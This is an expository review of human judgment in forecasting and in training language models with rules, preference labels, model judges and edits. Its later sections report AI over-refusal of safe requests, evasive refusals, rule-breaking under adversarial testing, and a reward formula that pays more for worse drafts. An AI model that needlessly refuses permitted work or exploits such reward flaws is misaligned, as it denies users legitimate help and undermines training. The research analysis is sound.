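The publisher sent weekly and monthly magazines to 5,902 points of sale. The researchers had 16 months of forecasts for each point of sale, which they added up to get 1,223 usable forecasts for whole issues. Of these, 850 were for regular issues and 373 were for "exceptional" ones that came with an extra, such as a DVD or a second magazine. The software predicted sales from past sales, so it had little relevant data when an issue came with something new.

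Nobody could check 5,902 forecasts for every issue. The system therefore added them up to a total, $M$, which an expert changed to a new total, $E$. With direct adjustment, the system then scaled the forecast $m_p$ for each shop $p$ by the same percentage:

$$\text{forecast}_p=m_p\times\frac{E}{M}.$$

If the software predicted 30,000 copies and the expert entered 33,000, every shop's forecast rose by 10%.

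In the version of learned weighting that De Baets uses as an illustration, the forecast for a shop depends on its last two sales figures, $s_1$ and $s_2$, the expert's total, and the size of the expert's change:

$$\text{forecast}_p=a_p s_1+b_p s_2+g_p E+h_p(E-M).$$

The system estimates the four weights separately for each shop from past data, so the expert's influence can vary by shop. For example, if the expert often raises forecasts because of good weather, a kiosk in a tourist resort may need a large increase and a rural newsagent almost none.

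| | No judgment | Direct adjustment | Learned weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error | 25.03% | 26.18% | 21.88% |
| Median percentage error | 9.95% | 10.83% | 8.24% |
| Profit, as a share of the maximum | 82.00% | 77.17% | 82.80% |

Elsewhere the thesis gives the mean error for learned weighting as 22.54%, which would still be the lowest of the three. The small difference between direct adjustment and no judgment could be due to chance, but learned weighting was better than both by a statistically significant margin.

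To calculate profit, the researchers gave each set of forecasts to a program that works out how many copies each shop should receive. The program accounts for the revenue from a sale and the costs of printing and delivering copies and collecting unsold ones. The maximum profit is what the publisher would make if every shop received exactly as many copies as it could sell.

Direct adjustment lowered profit by almost five points but barely changed the average error. This is probably because profit depends on having the right number of copies in each shop, and a uniform percentage increase sends too many to some shops and too few to others. Learned weighting avoids this by fitting separate weights for each shop, so some of its advantage may come from distributing the copies better.

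Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from the software's total for all shops, $M$, rather than from the expert. The learned equation uses $M$, but the original shop forecasts did not. The study did not include a version with $M$ but without the expert's number, which would have shown whether $M$ contributed to the gain.

### Removing optimism along with knowledge

The expert changed 98% of the forecasts, by an average of about 25%. Under learned weighting, 69% of forecasts differed from the software's, and the average change was about 5%.

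That caution avoided large errors but also gave up large improvements. When the expert raised a forecast directly, the error grew by 19.91 percentage points on average, and when the expert lowered one, it shrank by 18.24 points. With learned weighting, the error fell by 1.97 points for forecasts that ended up above the software's and by 5.01 points for those that ended up below. These groups contain different issues, since the expert raised 608 forecasts and the learned equation raised 384, so the averages don't show that the same increases went from harmful to helpful.

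Comparing types of issue avoids this problem, because the same magazines appear in every column. The errors without judgment in this table are calculated from the errors and gains that De Baets reports.

| Mean percentage error | No judgment | Direct adjustment | Learned weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 regular issues | 13.9% | 26.3% | 11.0% |
| 373 exceptional issues | 50.4% | 26.0% | 46.7% |

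The expert's adjustments nearly doubled the forecast error on regular issues and almost halved it on exceptional ones. Learned weighting eliminated the added error on regular issues, but it improved the forecasts for exceptional issues by only 3.72 points, compared with 24.42 for direct adjustment. It filtered out most of the expert's knowledge about DVDs and other extras along with the unfounded changes.

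One likely reason is that the weights vary by shop but not by type of issue. Suppose an expert's changes are all of similar size, and are exactly right for the three issues in ten that are exceptional but groundless for the seven regular ones. The groundless changes bring the best single weight down to 0.3, which cuts a justified increase of 10,000 copies to 3,000.

The publisher knew in advance which issues had extras. If it had used the expert's number for those and learned weighting for the rest, the average error would have been about 15.6%, far lower than with any single method. If it had used direct adjustment for issues with extras and ignored the expert on regular ones, the average error would still have fallen to 17.6%. These rules were chosen after seeing the results, so the gain on new magazines could be smaller. De Baets also suggests looking for rules about when to use each method.

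The size of a change mattered too. The smaller half of the expert's direct changes had little effect on accuracy, the next quarter improved it by 5.99 points, and the largest quarter worsened it by 8.89 points. But under learned weighting, nearly nine-tenths of the total gain came from the largest quarter of changes. Large changes were therefore worth making when the expert's past accuracy supported them.

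### Why increases go wrong

Other companies' records show the same difference between upward and downward adjustments. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. Planners had changed more than 12,000 of the roughly 66,000 forecasts collected. The final version of the study is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), and *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) explains its lessons for managers.

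At the three manufacturers, planners' changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points on average. Lowering forecasts cut the mean error from 46.9% to 26.6%, while raising them increased it from 29.1% to 39.6%. The median error of the raised forecasts fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad changes caused most of the increase in their mean error.

With 34% of the manufacturers' increases, sales turned out lower than the software's original forecast, so the change was in the wrong direction. Another 32% were in the right direction but too large, so two-thirds of the raised forecasts were too high. After a change in the wrong direction, a third of the changes in the following month were also wrong, so planners were not merely expecting the effect of a promotion a month too early.

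Fildes and Goodwin attribute most of this to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They suggest planners are more realistic when they lower a forecast. They also say banning increases would have improved accuracy by over 20 points instead of 3.6. But the 20 points is the average gain on only the forecasts that planners lowered, while the 3.6 is the average over all the forecasts they changed. Averaged over all the changed forecasts, the gain from banning increases would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what the planners achieved.

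The retailer's upward adjustments looked even worse, raising the mean error from 32% to 65%. In many cases, though, its staff were estimating how much stock would keep the shops from running out, rather than the most likely sales, and they called that number a forecast. Estimating this was reasonable, but other managers could mistake the number for expected sales and add their own safety margin.

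Planners may confuse the demand they expect with the stock they want to hold, even when they know the difference. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which forecasters predicted too much demand if they knew the company had a demanding target for keeping products in stock. They did so even though they were told to predict the most likely demand and were rewarded for accuracy. In a new experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, the tendency was stronger during promotions. Some of what looks like optimism in company records may therefore be a stock reserve hidden in the forecast. Both make the forecast too high, but a company would need different remedies for them.

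### Large changes and small ones

Fildes and Goodwin found that larger changes usually helped more. They reason that a large change takes courage, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners tend to have good evidence for making one. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger half of increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%.

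Planners made many small changes to forecasts for reasons that had little to do with the products, sometimes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then get tired and let the rest through, which would mean that a product's place on the agenda affects its forecast.

Fildes and colleagues found in their 2006 analysis that forbidding small changes did not help. When they removed the smaller half of changes from a set of later data, the mean error rose in three of the four groups. For the manufacturers' decreases, it rose from 29.8% to 36.0%, because many small decreases had moved the forecast in the right direction. Accuracy also fell in Goodwin's laboratory test of such a ban, described in the previous section.

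Learning how much weight to give a planner's changes worked better. The researchers fitted an equation to roughly the first 80% of each company's data, with one weight for the software's forecast and another for the planner's change. They tested this equation and a simple average of the planner's and the software's forecasts on the remaining data. The table gives the mean percentage errors for this later data.

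| Changes | Software alone | Direct adjustment | Simple average | Learned weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' increases | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers' decreases | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer's increases | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer's decreases | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Learned weighting had a lower mean error than direct adjustment in every group. For the manufacturers' increases, it did little more than remove the error that the planners had added. For their decreases, it kept the full benefit of the planners' judgment, whereas the publisher's equation did not keep the full benefit of judgment for exceptional issues. This is probably because Fildes and colleagues estimated separate weights for increases and decreases at each company, so the planners' poor record on increases did not reduce the weight on their decreases.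 A simple average halves every adjustment, so it helped with the increases but lost much of the benefit of the decreases.

The two studies suggest that learned weighting works well if it can separate the situations where a person is reliable from those where they are not. The direction of the adjustment separated them well enough at the four companies, but the type of issue might have worked better at the publisher.

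### Larger collections of records

Results from so few companies might not apply elsewhere, and later researchers have used much more data. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Decreases, especially large ones, usually improved a forecast, while increases were more likely to make it worse. Results varied widely between companies. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the analysis, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% across the data sets, apparently for the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate.

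The combined data offered only weak evidence that planners used information the software lacked well. They seemed to react to things that were irrelevant or not very informative. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention a large error in the previous forecast as one possible reason for an adjustment. Such an error may be a random fluctuation that doesn't help predict the next month. But correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate, so a company can recover some value from flawed adjustments.

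McKinley and colleagues found that people react more strongly to errors when AI makes them, so reactions to recent errors may become stronger as companies adopt AI. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. However, planners made smaller changes as the algorithm became more accurate. The danger of overreaction is greatest soon after a new system is introduced, when it may still make obvious mistakes and planners expect a lot of it.

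*Judgmental forecast adjustments over different time horizons* (Van den Broeke, De Baets and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 307,200 forecast changes in eight business cases. As the sale approached, planners made more changes, and the changes became larger and more positive. Both early and late changes could reduce accuracy, even though planners had more recent information when they made the late ones. Late increases also leave a factory little time to respond.

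The largest study, *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022), covers 30 million AI-generated forecasts that planners at a grocery retailer could adjust. Each forecast was for one product in one shop on one day. The planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate.

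*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from the researchers' university, KLU, reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that half of their changes helped. Planners often corrected for weather or discounts that the AI system had already accounted for. For example, if the system has raised its ice-cream forecast because of a heatwave, a planner who raises it again for the same reason counts the heatwave twice. The more data an algorithm uses, the more often its forecast will already include what a planner knows. When planners knew something the system could not, such as a local event or a competitor's actions, the chance that a change would help could rise above 70%.

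### Where overrides help

Economic forecasters have a somewhat better record. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models with three models that ran without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall, with important exceptions. More often than not, the same models were also more accurate with adjustment than without it. Even so, the forecasters tended to adjust their models' results too much. Like the manufacturers' planners, they had useful information but overestimated its importance.

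A person may also have an advantage over a model that has few past cases to learn from. Four accounting researchers studied this at a car-parts retailer and described the results in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, an article in FM magazine. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average shop has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts to stock, and a few managers can overrule it.

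For one category of products, the managers overruled the model in 48% of decisions. The researchers judged that the managers were probably wrong to overrule it in 38% of all decisions, which implies that only about one override in five was right. But the managers' judgment improved decisions about new parts with little sales history and parts with volatile demand. They were also somewhat more likely to intervene in these cases, so they had some sense of where the model was weak.

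The car-parts study also shows that decreases are not always the safer choice. Only 7% of overrides in company-owned shops were downward, meaning that managers declined to stock a part the model recommended, compared with 37% in independently owned shops. The independent owners were more worried about cash and saw the model as a sales ploy, and managers tended to give in to them. This made decisions worse, because the rejected parts would often have sold. The manufacturers' planners probably lowered forecasts mainly when they had evidence of weak demand, but these managers were also responding to pressure from owners. A company that trusts every decrease because decreases did well elsewhere could therefore be adopting its managers' bias.

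Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, reached a different conclusion about new products. In an experiment at a large consumer-goods company that supplies an online retailer in China, they randomly assigned 1,888 products to one of three arrangements, in which experts could intervene at no stage of the forecasting process, at the main stages, or at every stage. They kept these arrangements in place for 50 weeks and compared accuracy in the final week.

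Human involvement helped most with longer-term forecasts when uncertainty was low, as it tends to be for established products, and least with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high. The researchers suggest that people mistake random movements in recent sales for meaningful signals, while a longer sales history gives them reliable data to combine with their knowledge of the market.

The car-parts managers did well with new products, where Revilla and colleagues would expect people to do badly. This may be because the managers chose when to overrule the model, so they could do it only for parts they knew something about, such as a new part that fits a popular car. An expert assigned to a new product by lottery may know nothing special about it. Choosing whether to stock a part also requires less precision than predicting how many a shop will sell. Neither study tested these explanations.

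### What the records leave out

The same problem affects nearly all company records, because planners choose which forecasts to change. At the three manufacturers, the software's median error was about 14% on forecasts that planners left alone and about 20% on those they changed. Planners apparently picked products that were harder to predict. But they left a few forecasts with very large errors unchanged, which raised the mean error for unchanged forecasts to 60.5%.

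Records can therefore show whether the changes planners chose to make helped, but not what would happen if a company required more changes, allowed fewer, or asked different people to make them. If planners at the grocery retailer had reviewed every forecast instead of changing 5%, their success rate might have been much lower than half. To find out, a company has to assign forecasts at random, as Revilla and colleagues did.

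The recorded benefit of human judgment also depends on how good the software was, and the statistical methods at the four companies were far from best practice. For the products whose forecasts the retailer's planners lowered, the software's forecasts had a mean error of 40.9% and the planners' had 28.5%. Simply repeating the last sales figure would have given 24.5%, so some of the planners' improvement reflects how weak the software was.

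Most records also lack the reason for each change. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies observed did so effectively. A 20% increase looks the same in the data whether the planner has seen a signed contract for a promotion or just has a hunch. Researchers have to infer private information from the size of a change or from its success. Human-Guided Learning would help because it has the planner report the event.

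Finally, sales can understate demand. If a planner lowers a forecast and the company sends a shop fewer magazines, the shop may sell out at exactly the lower number. The decrease then looks accurate, although more customers wanted a copy. Increases don't benefit in the same way, because extra stock does not create buyers. This could explain part of the advantage of decreases, particularly where companies deliver little more than they expect to sell. To find out how much, a researcher would need to know how often each shop ran out.

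## Language models trained on written rules and on preference labels

A publisher can eventually check a forecast against sales, but researchers have no such figure for whether a chatbot should have answered a question about weapons, or how politely it should have declined. They have to ask people or other models to judge the replies, so the results depend on who the judges were, in training and in the final test, and what instructions they had.

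### Written rules with people as judges

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot that the AI company DeepMind trained to follow 23 written rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". In one task, paid participants chose the best of several replies, which produced ordinary preference labels. In another, they were given a single rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained one reward model on the preference labels and another on the rule judgments. The second model takes a conversation and the text of a rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. The researchers then trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning, rewarding each reply for its preference score plus its average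 score on the rules.

Sparrow's rules are general statements, but the chatbot learned them from people's judgments of individual conversations. The rules were not binding, because people's liking for a reply could outweigh a broken rule if it was strong enough.

The final version, which also generated eight candidate replies and kept the best-scoring one, broke the rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so. Training on the preference scores alone made the replies more popular but increased violations. Many of the people choosing between replies had never worked with the rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect they sometimes picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

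The researchers also tested whether detailed rules work better than one general rule against harmful statements. People judged 1,078 conversations both ways. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the same verdicts, but only one received the text of the rules. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, that classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other. With half the data the figures were 81% and 69%, so the classifier with the rules did better with half the labels than the other did with all of them.

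Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used people's judgments to build a limit. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm judgments trained a cost model, which gives unsafe answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score. Training raised the expected reward subject to

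$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0,$$

where $C(x,y)$ is the cost of answering message $x$ with $y$, and $d$ is a margin that the developer chooses. As in a CMDP, a Lagrange multiplier enforced the limit.

This limit applies to the average cost, whereas the limits that Roy and colleagues set for game characters apply to rates. The costs are graded, so with a margin of zero, nine very safe answers with a cost of −1 would offset one very unsafe answer with a cost of 8. Some later methods require more than a low average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs.

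After three rounds of labelling and training, a model with seven billion parameters gave harmful answers to 2.45% of the test questions, down from 53.08%, and human judges also found it more helpful. Dai and colleagues then kept the reward and cost models but tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the multiplier. None did as well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, much as with the hand-set penalties in the game experiments.

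Separating the two questions also made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. That comparison changed both the labels and the training method, so it doesn't show which was responsible. It also doesn't test rules against labels, because apart from the margin and the 14 categories, everything the model learned from people came from their judgments of single answers.

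### A model as the judge

Sparrow and Safe RLHF both need many human judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model judge harm instead. They began with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which would readily explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. After each harmful reply, they drew one of 16 written principles at random and told the chatbot to use it to criticise and rewrite the reply. They did this four times for each of 182,831 messages, most of which a model had written, and trained a language model on the rewritten replies.

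In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of replies, and another model chose the better one according to a randomly drawn principle. This produced 182,831 labels about harm without any human judgments. The researchers trained a reward model on these and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, then used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the chatbot trained on principles less harmful than chatbots trained on human labels about harm. But those labels came from an earlier project that had asked workers simply to choose the more harmless reply, and the workers had often rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer replies in which the chatbot explained its objections. This put the chatbots trained on the old labels at a disadvantage, because they had been trained toward a goal that the researchers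 had since abandoned. The chatbots also had different starting points, because only the one trained on principles had first learned from rewritten replies.

The wording of the principles may have contributed less than the results suggest. Using more principles did not lower the rewritten replies' harmfulness scores. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate, but its rewritten replies were usually less harmful than the originals. Perhaps the principles mainly prompted the model to apply what it had learned about harm from its training text.

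Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle such as choosing the less harmful reply leaves too much to the judging model. Working at OpenAI, they started from a detailed policy that specified which requests the chatbot should fulfil, which it should refuse briefly, and which it should decline with sympathy. They broke the policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

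$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i .$$

The first term comes from a reward model trained only on labels about helpfulness. To find the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated four replies to each request, ranging from ideal to unacceptable under the policy, and fitted the weights so that the total reward put them in the right order with a gap of at least 1. People thus set the order of preference, and the fitting determines how strongly to enforce it. For example, if the helpfulness model gives burglary instructions a score of 3 and a polite refusal a score of 1, the weighted statements must favour the refusal by at least 3.

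The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. For comparison, annotators who knew the same policy and had labelled similar requests for months rated four replies to each of about 6,700 requests. The researchers then judged the trained chatbots' replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
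|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness labels and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

On a measure that combines the two columns, the chatbot trained on rules scored 97.1. The one trained on human safety labels scored 91.7, lower than a chatbot with no safety training (95.8). However, this measure treats unsafe replies and needless refusals as about equally bad. The percentages work out to 9 unsafe replies and 8 needless refusals for the chatbot trained on rules, and no unsafe replies and 41 needless refusals for the one trained on labels. On this mix of requests, the labels were the better choice for anyone who thinks an unsafe reply is at least four times as bad as a needless refusal. On a separate set of 790 unsafe requests, replies were safe 99.8% of the time with labels and 96.0% with rules.

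The needless refusals occurred mainly because the annotators' data contained too few examples of refusals with low ratings, even though the annotators knew that the policy allowed safe requests. The first chatbot trained on this data refused every safe request in the test, and the researchers had to repair the data before running the comparison. A rule to answer safe requests doesn't depend on how many bad refusals are in the data.

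### When the guidance and the judge change together

| Method | General guidance from people | Who judged single replies | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 23 rules | People | One general rule, also judged by people |
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles | A model, for harm | Human labels from an earlier project |
| Safe RLHF | 14 categories and a limit | People | Fixed weights, and single overall labels |
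| Rule-Based Rewards | A detailed policy | A model, for safety | Labels from people who knew the same policy |

Of these four, only Rule-Based Rewards comes close to a fair comparison of rules and labels. But its annotators were applying written rules, so the experiment compared two ways of training a chatbot to follow the same policy. It can't show whether people know things about good replies that the policy left out.

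The main difficulty with this kind of evidence is that training on a constitution usually replaces preference labels with written principles and human judges with a model at the same time. If the chatbot improves, the improvement may come from the principles or from a judge that is more careful, more consistent or better at spotting harm.

Separating the two explanations would take four groups, with people and a model each judging replies with and without the principles. Sparrow covers part of the human comparison, since people agreed more when they had specific rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues kept the policy the same and changed the judge, but they also changed how the judgments reached the chatbot. The human ratings went into a reward model, where they made up about 1% of the data, while the grader's scores were used directly in reinforcement learning. Neither study tested a model that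 judged replies without any principles. If such a model did as well as one with a constitution, the constitution would be contributing little.

In the same study, results depended heavily on which model did the grading, even though the rules stayed the same. The smallest grader judged about 44% of the statements in a hand-labelled set correctly, and the largest about 94%. Chatbots trained with larger graders also refused fewer safe requests. In the online shop, the principle "promise only what our returns policy allows" would work only as well as the grader interpreted the returns policy.

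### A separate score for each principle

More recent work divides principles into finer questions and keeps the answers apart for longer. In *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025), language models expanded three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions in 40 groups, which the researchers lightly edited. Failing one of the yes-or-no questions gives the whole group a score of −1. Otherwise, the group receives the lowest grade on any of its questions, where an A counts as 1 and an F as −1. Each principle's score is the average of its groups, and the reward for a reply is

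$$R=\min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}}+s_{\text{honest}}+s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right).$$

A reply that scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness averages 0.5, but its reward is −0.5. Under this one-line rule, no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm, and anyone who disagrees with it can see exactly what to change.

A written formula also makes mistakes easier to find. The chatbot in this study writes a draft, reflects on it and then writes a revision. Its total reward is the draft's reward $R_1$ plus the revision's reward $R_2$, with a bonus of ten times the improvement. If the revision is better than the draft, this comes to

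$$R_1+R_2+10(R_2-R_1)=11R_2-9R_1 ,$$

so a worse draft earns more. A terrible draft followed by a perfect revision earns 20, while two perfect replies earn 2. Dineen and colleagues report that harmful drafts persisted after training and expect longer training to reduce them. Their formula suggests the opposite, at least where the revision is good.

They compared their method with DPO on a model without safety training. The safety tests counted only the revision.

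| | QA-LIGN, 100 updates | DPO, 100 updates | DPO, 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to harmful requests | 18.7% | 34.9% | 18.4% |
| Unsafe replies to deliberate attacks | 51.8% | 67.3% | 43.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 0.7% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

With equal numbers of updates, the questions did better on every measure. But no person supplied the labels for DPO. For each request, the researchers labelled a safety-trained model's reply as better and an untrained model's reply as worse, so the study compared detailed questions with very crude labels. The two methods also required very different amounts of computation for the same number of updates. Each update with the questions covered 16 requests with five attempts at each, and by the researchers' formula, 167 checks on every attempt would need 13,360 calls to the judging model per update.

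Even written weights don't fully determine how principles trade off. Girgis and colleagues show that if developers add up weighted scores before the usual rescaling in GRPO, each score's influence is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation within the group of replies. If a document gives helpfulness and honesty equal weights, but the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the honesty scores one of 0.1, helpfulness has five times as much influence as honesty.

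### Recovering principles from labels

With enough preference labels, someone may be able to guess the reasons behind them. Findeis and colleagues developed inverse constitutional AI to do this. As Bell and colleagues describe it, a language model proposes principles that could explain people's choices, and the method groups similar proposals and picks one at random from each group. It then keeps those that best predict the choices in the whole data set.

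Several principles can often explain the same choice. In one case from *Beyond Preferences*, a user wrote a sentence containing two made-up words, and both replies politely asked what it meant. The annotator preferred the longer reply, explaining in writing that the shorter one seemed snarky because it told the user to rephrase the question in English. Without that explanation, an obvious guess would be that people like detail.

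There is also a limit on how much any list of principles can recover, because people disagree. Suppose that two randomly chosen labellers agree on a share $a$ of pairs. A list that takes no account of who is judging can predict an individual's choices at most

$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{a-\frac12}{2}}$$

of the time. If the agreement rates in Safe RLHF are shares of this kind, even a perfect list could predict no more than 74% of the overall preferences, or 81% of the separate judgments of helpfulness. The rest comes from chance and from differences between people. A constitution leaves out both. Losing the chance part does no harm, but the differences may include knowledge that only some annotators have.

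Even if a list of principles predicts the annotators' choices well, it may not contain their actual reasons, since different lists can predict equally well. A list also doesn't necessarily determine the choices, as Clifford and colleagues found when they applied the same principles in two ways.

Bell and colleagues compared ten principles from inverse constitutional AI with ten from their own method, which took five from annotators' written reasons and five from a survey about how AI should behave in general. The inverse constitutional AI principles are almost entirely about style, such as clear structure, elaboration and detailed answers, while the other ten also cover accuracy, harm and impartiality.

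Fairness came up in 0.7% of the annotators' reasons but in 11.5% of the survey answers, and safety came up in 2.5% of the reasons but in 10.7% of the answers. The difference reflects what the annotators had to choose between. If both replies are harmless, the choice between them doesn't show how much the annotator cares about harm. Labels on the replies of a well-behaved model can therefore omit some of what people consider most important.

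Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the second for their own use and 40 for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 rated the second higher and 2 rated it lower. The result was less clear for coherence and for whether a diverse community could accept it, where 25 rated the second constitution higher and 16 rated the two equally.

When another 50 people rated single principles without seeing the full lists, the advantage disappeared. Principles from the two lists did not differ significantly in how much people agreed with them or wanted them to govern AI. On fairness, principles from the first list actually scored slightly higher, at 4.33 out of 5 compared with 4.08. Bell and colleagues conclude that the composition of a constitution affects its appeal. The simplest explanation is that few people object to a principle about clear structure unless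 they can see that the rest of the list doesn't mention harm.

The researchers also trained a model on each constitution, with another model as the judge. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with 62.4% for the second constitution and 62.1% for the first. On a test of social bias in which 0 means no lean towards stereotypes, they scored 0.063 and 0.061 when the question left the answer open, and 0.026 and 0.024 when it contained the answer. The second constitution's instruction to act impartially and without bias had no visible effect on the bias scores.

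The two models differed much more in their replies to 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the model trained on the second constitution and 37% of replies from the other model. Both models had the same judge, so the content of the principles evidently mattered here, unlike their number in Constitutional AI.

### What rules and labels leave out

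Written rules miss whatever their writers didn't think of. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to look for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed kinds of harm that none of Sparrow's specific rules covered. The questions in QA-LIGN have the same weakness, since training never penalizes a fault that no question covers.

Some faults are also hard to express as rules about a single reply. Sparrow has a rule against stereotypes, which a person can check in a single conversation. But a chatbot could follow it in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. On ambiguous questions about people from different groups, Sparrow's bias towards stereotyped answers rose from 0.05 before training to 0.10 after, on a scale where 1 means every answer fits the stereotype. The people judging Sparrow might have caught this with a rule about proportions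 across many answers, but they saw one conversation at a time.

People often discover what a rule should contain by looking at outputs. After too much training, the chatbot in Constitutional AI became harsh or told users who had asked about something harmful that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They turned their judgments of particular replies into general guidance and stated the reason for it.

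Preference labels can convey preferences that nobody has put into words, such as a dislike of a slightly dismissive tone. But they also convey annotators' own habits when the instructions are vague. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

Labels also become outdated when priorities change. Anthropic's data still contained the labels that rewarded evasive replies after its researchers had decided that evasion was a fault, and correcting those labels would mean judging the same replies again. With written principles, a developer can edit a sentence and have a model produce new labels. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the principles only when a model answers. The model drafts a reply, scores it from 1 to 5 on each principle, and revises it if any score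 is too low. A hospital and a games company could use the same model with different principles, without collecting labels or retraining it. The extra steps make each answer slower and more expensive, but the revised replies can later be used as training data.

A developer can change priorities without discarding old labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues kept outdated safety labels that had made their chatbot refuse too much, and added their rules to the reward model trained on them without relabelling the data. Needless refusals fell by 10% and safety improved.

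## Language models trained on edited outputs

An annotator who rewrites a reply shows where the fault was and what should replace it, which an annotator who only picks the better of two replies doesn't do, and both replies may be poor. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) gives an example from software that drafts medical notes from recorded conversations. The software wrote "chest pain" both for a patient who had had more of it and for one who hadn't. Users changed the first note to "Confirms chest pain" and the second to "Denies chest pain". A ranking of two drafts could have taught the software this correction only if one of them had contained the missing word.

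Edits also avoid some difficult comparisons. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that people are less consistent when they rank pairs of translations than when they rate single translations on a five-point scale. Two plausible translations can differ in fluency, terminology and formality. An editor doesn't have to weigh these differences against each other, because the editor creates the second text to improve the first. Yao and colleagues warn, however, that they can't tell whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference.

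### What each use of an edit requires

Let $x$ be a customer's message, $d$ the model's draft and $e$ the edited version. Of the three ways to train on an edit described earlier, imitation raises

$$\log \pi(e\mid x).$$

Preference learning with DPO raises

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(e\mid x)}{\pi_0(e\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(d\mid x)}{\pi_0(d\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. The third method lowers a cost, the number of words that the person inserted, deleted or replaced.

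Misra and colleagues analyse when each method works. Suppose an editor turns any draft into the best possible reply with probability at least $\gamma$. If $D$ measures how far a set of replies is from the best ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$D_{\text{edited}}\le(1-\gamma)\,D_{\text{draft}}.$$

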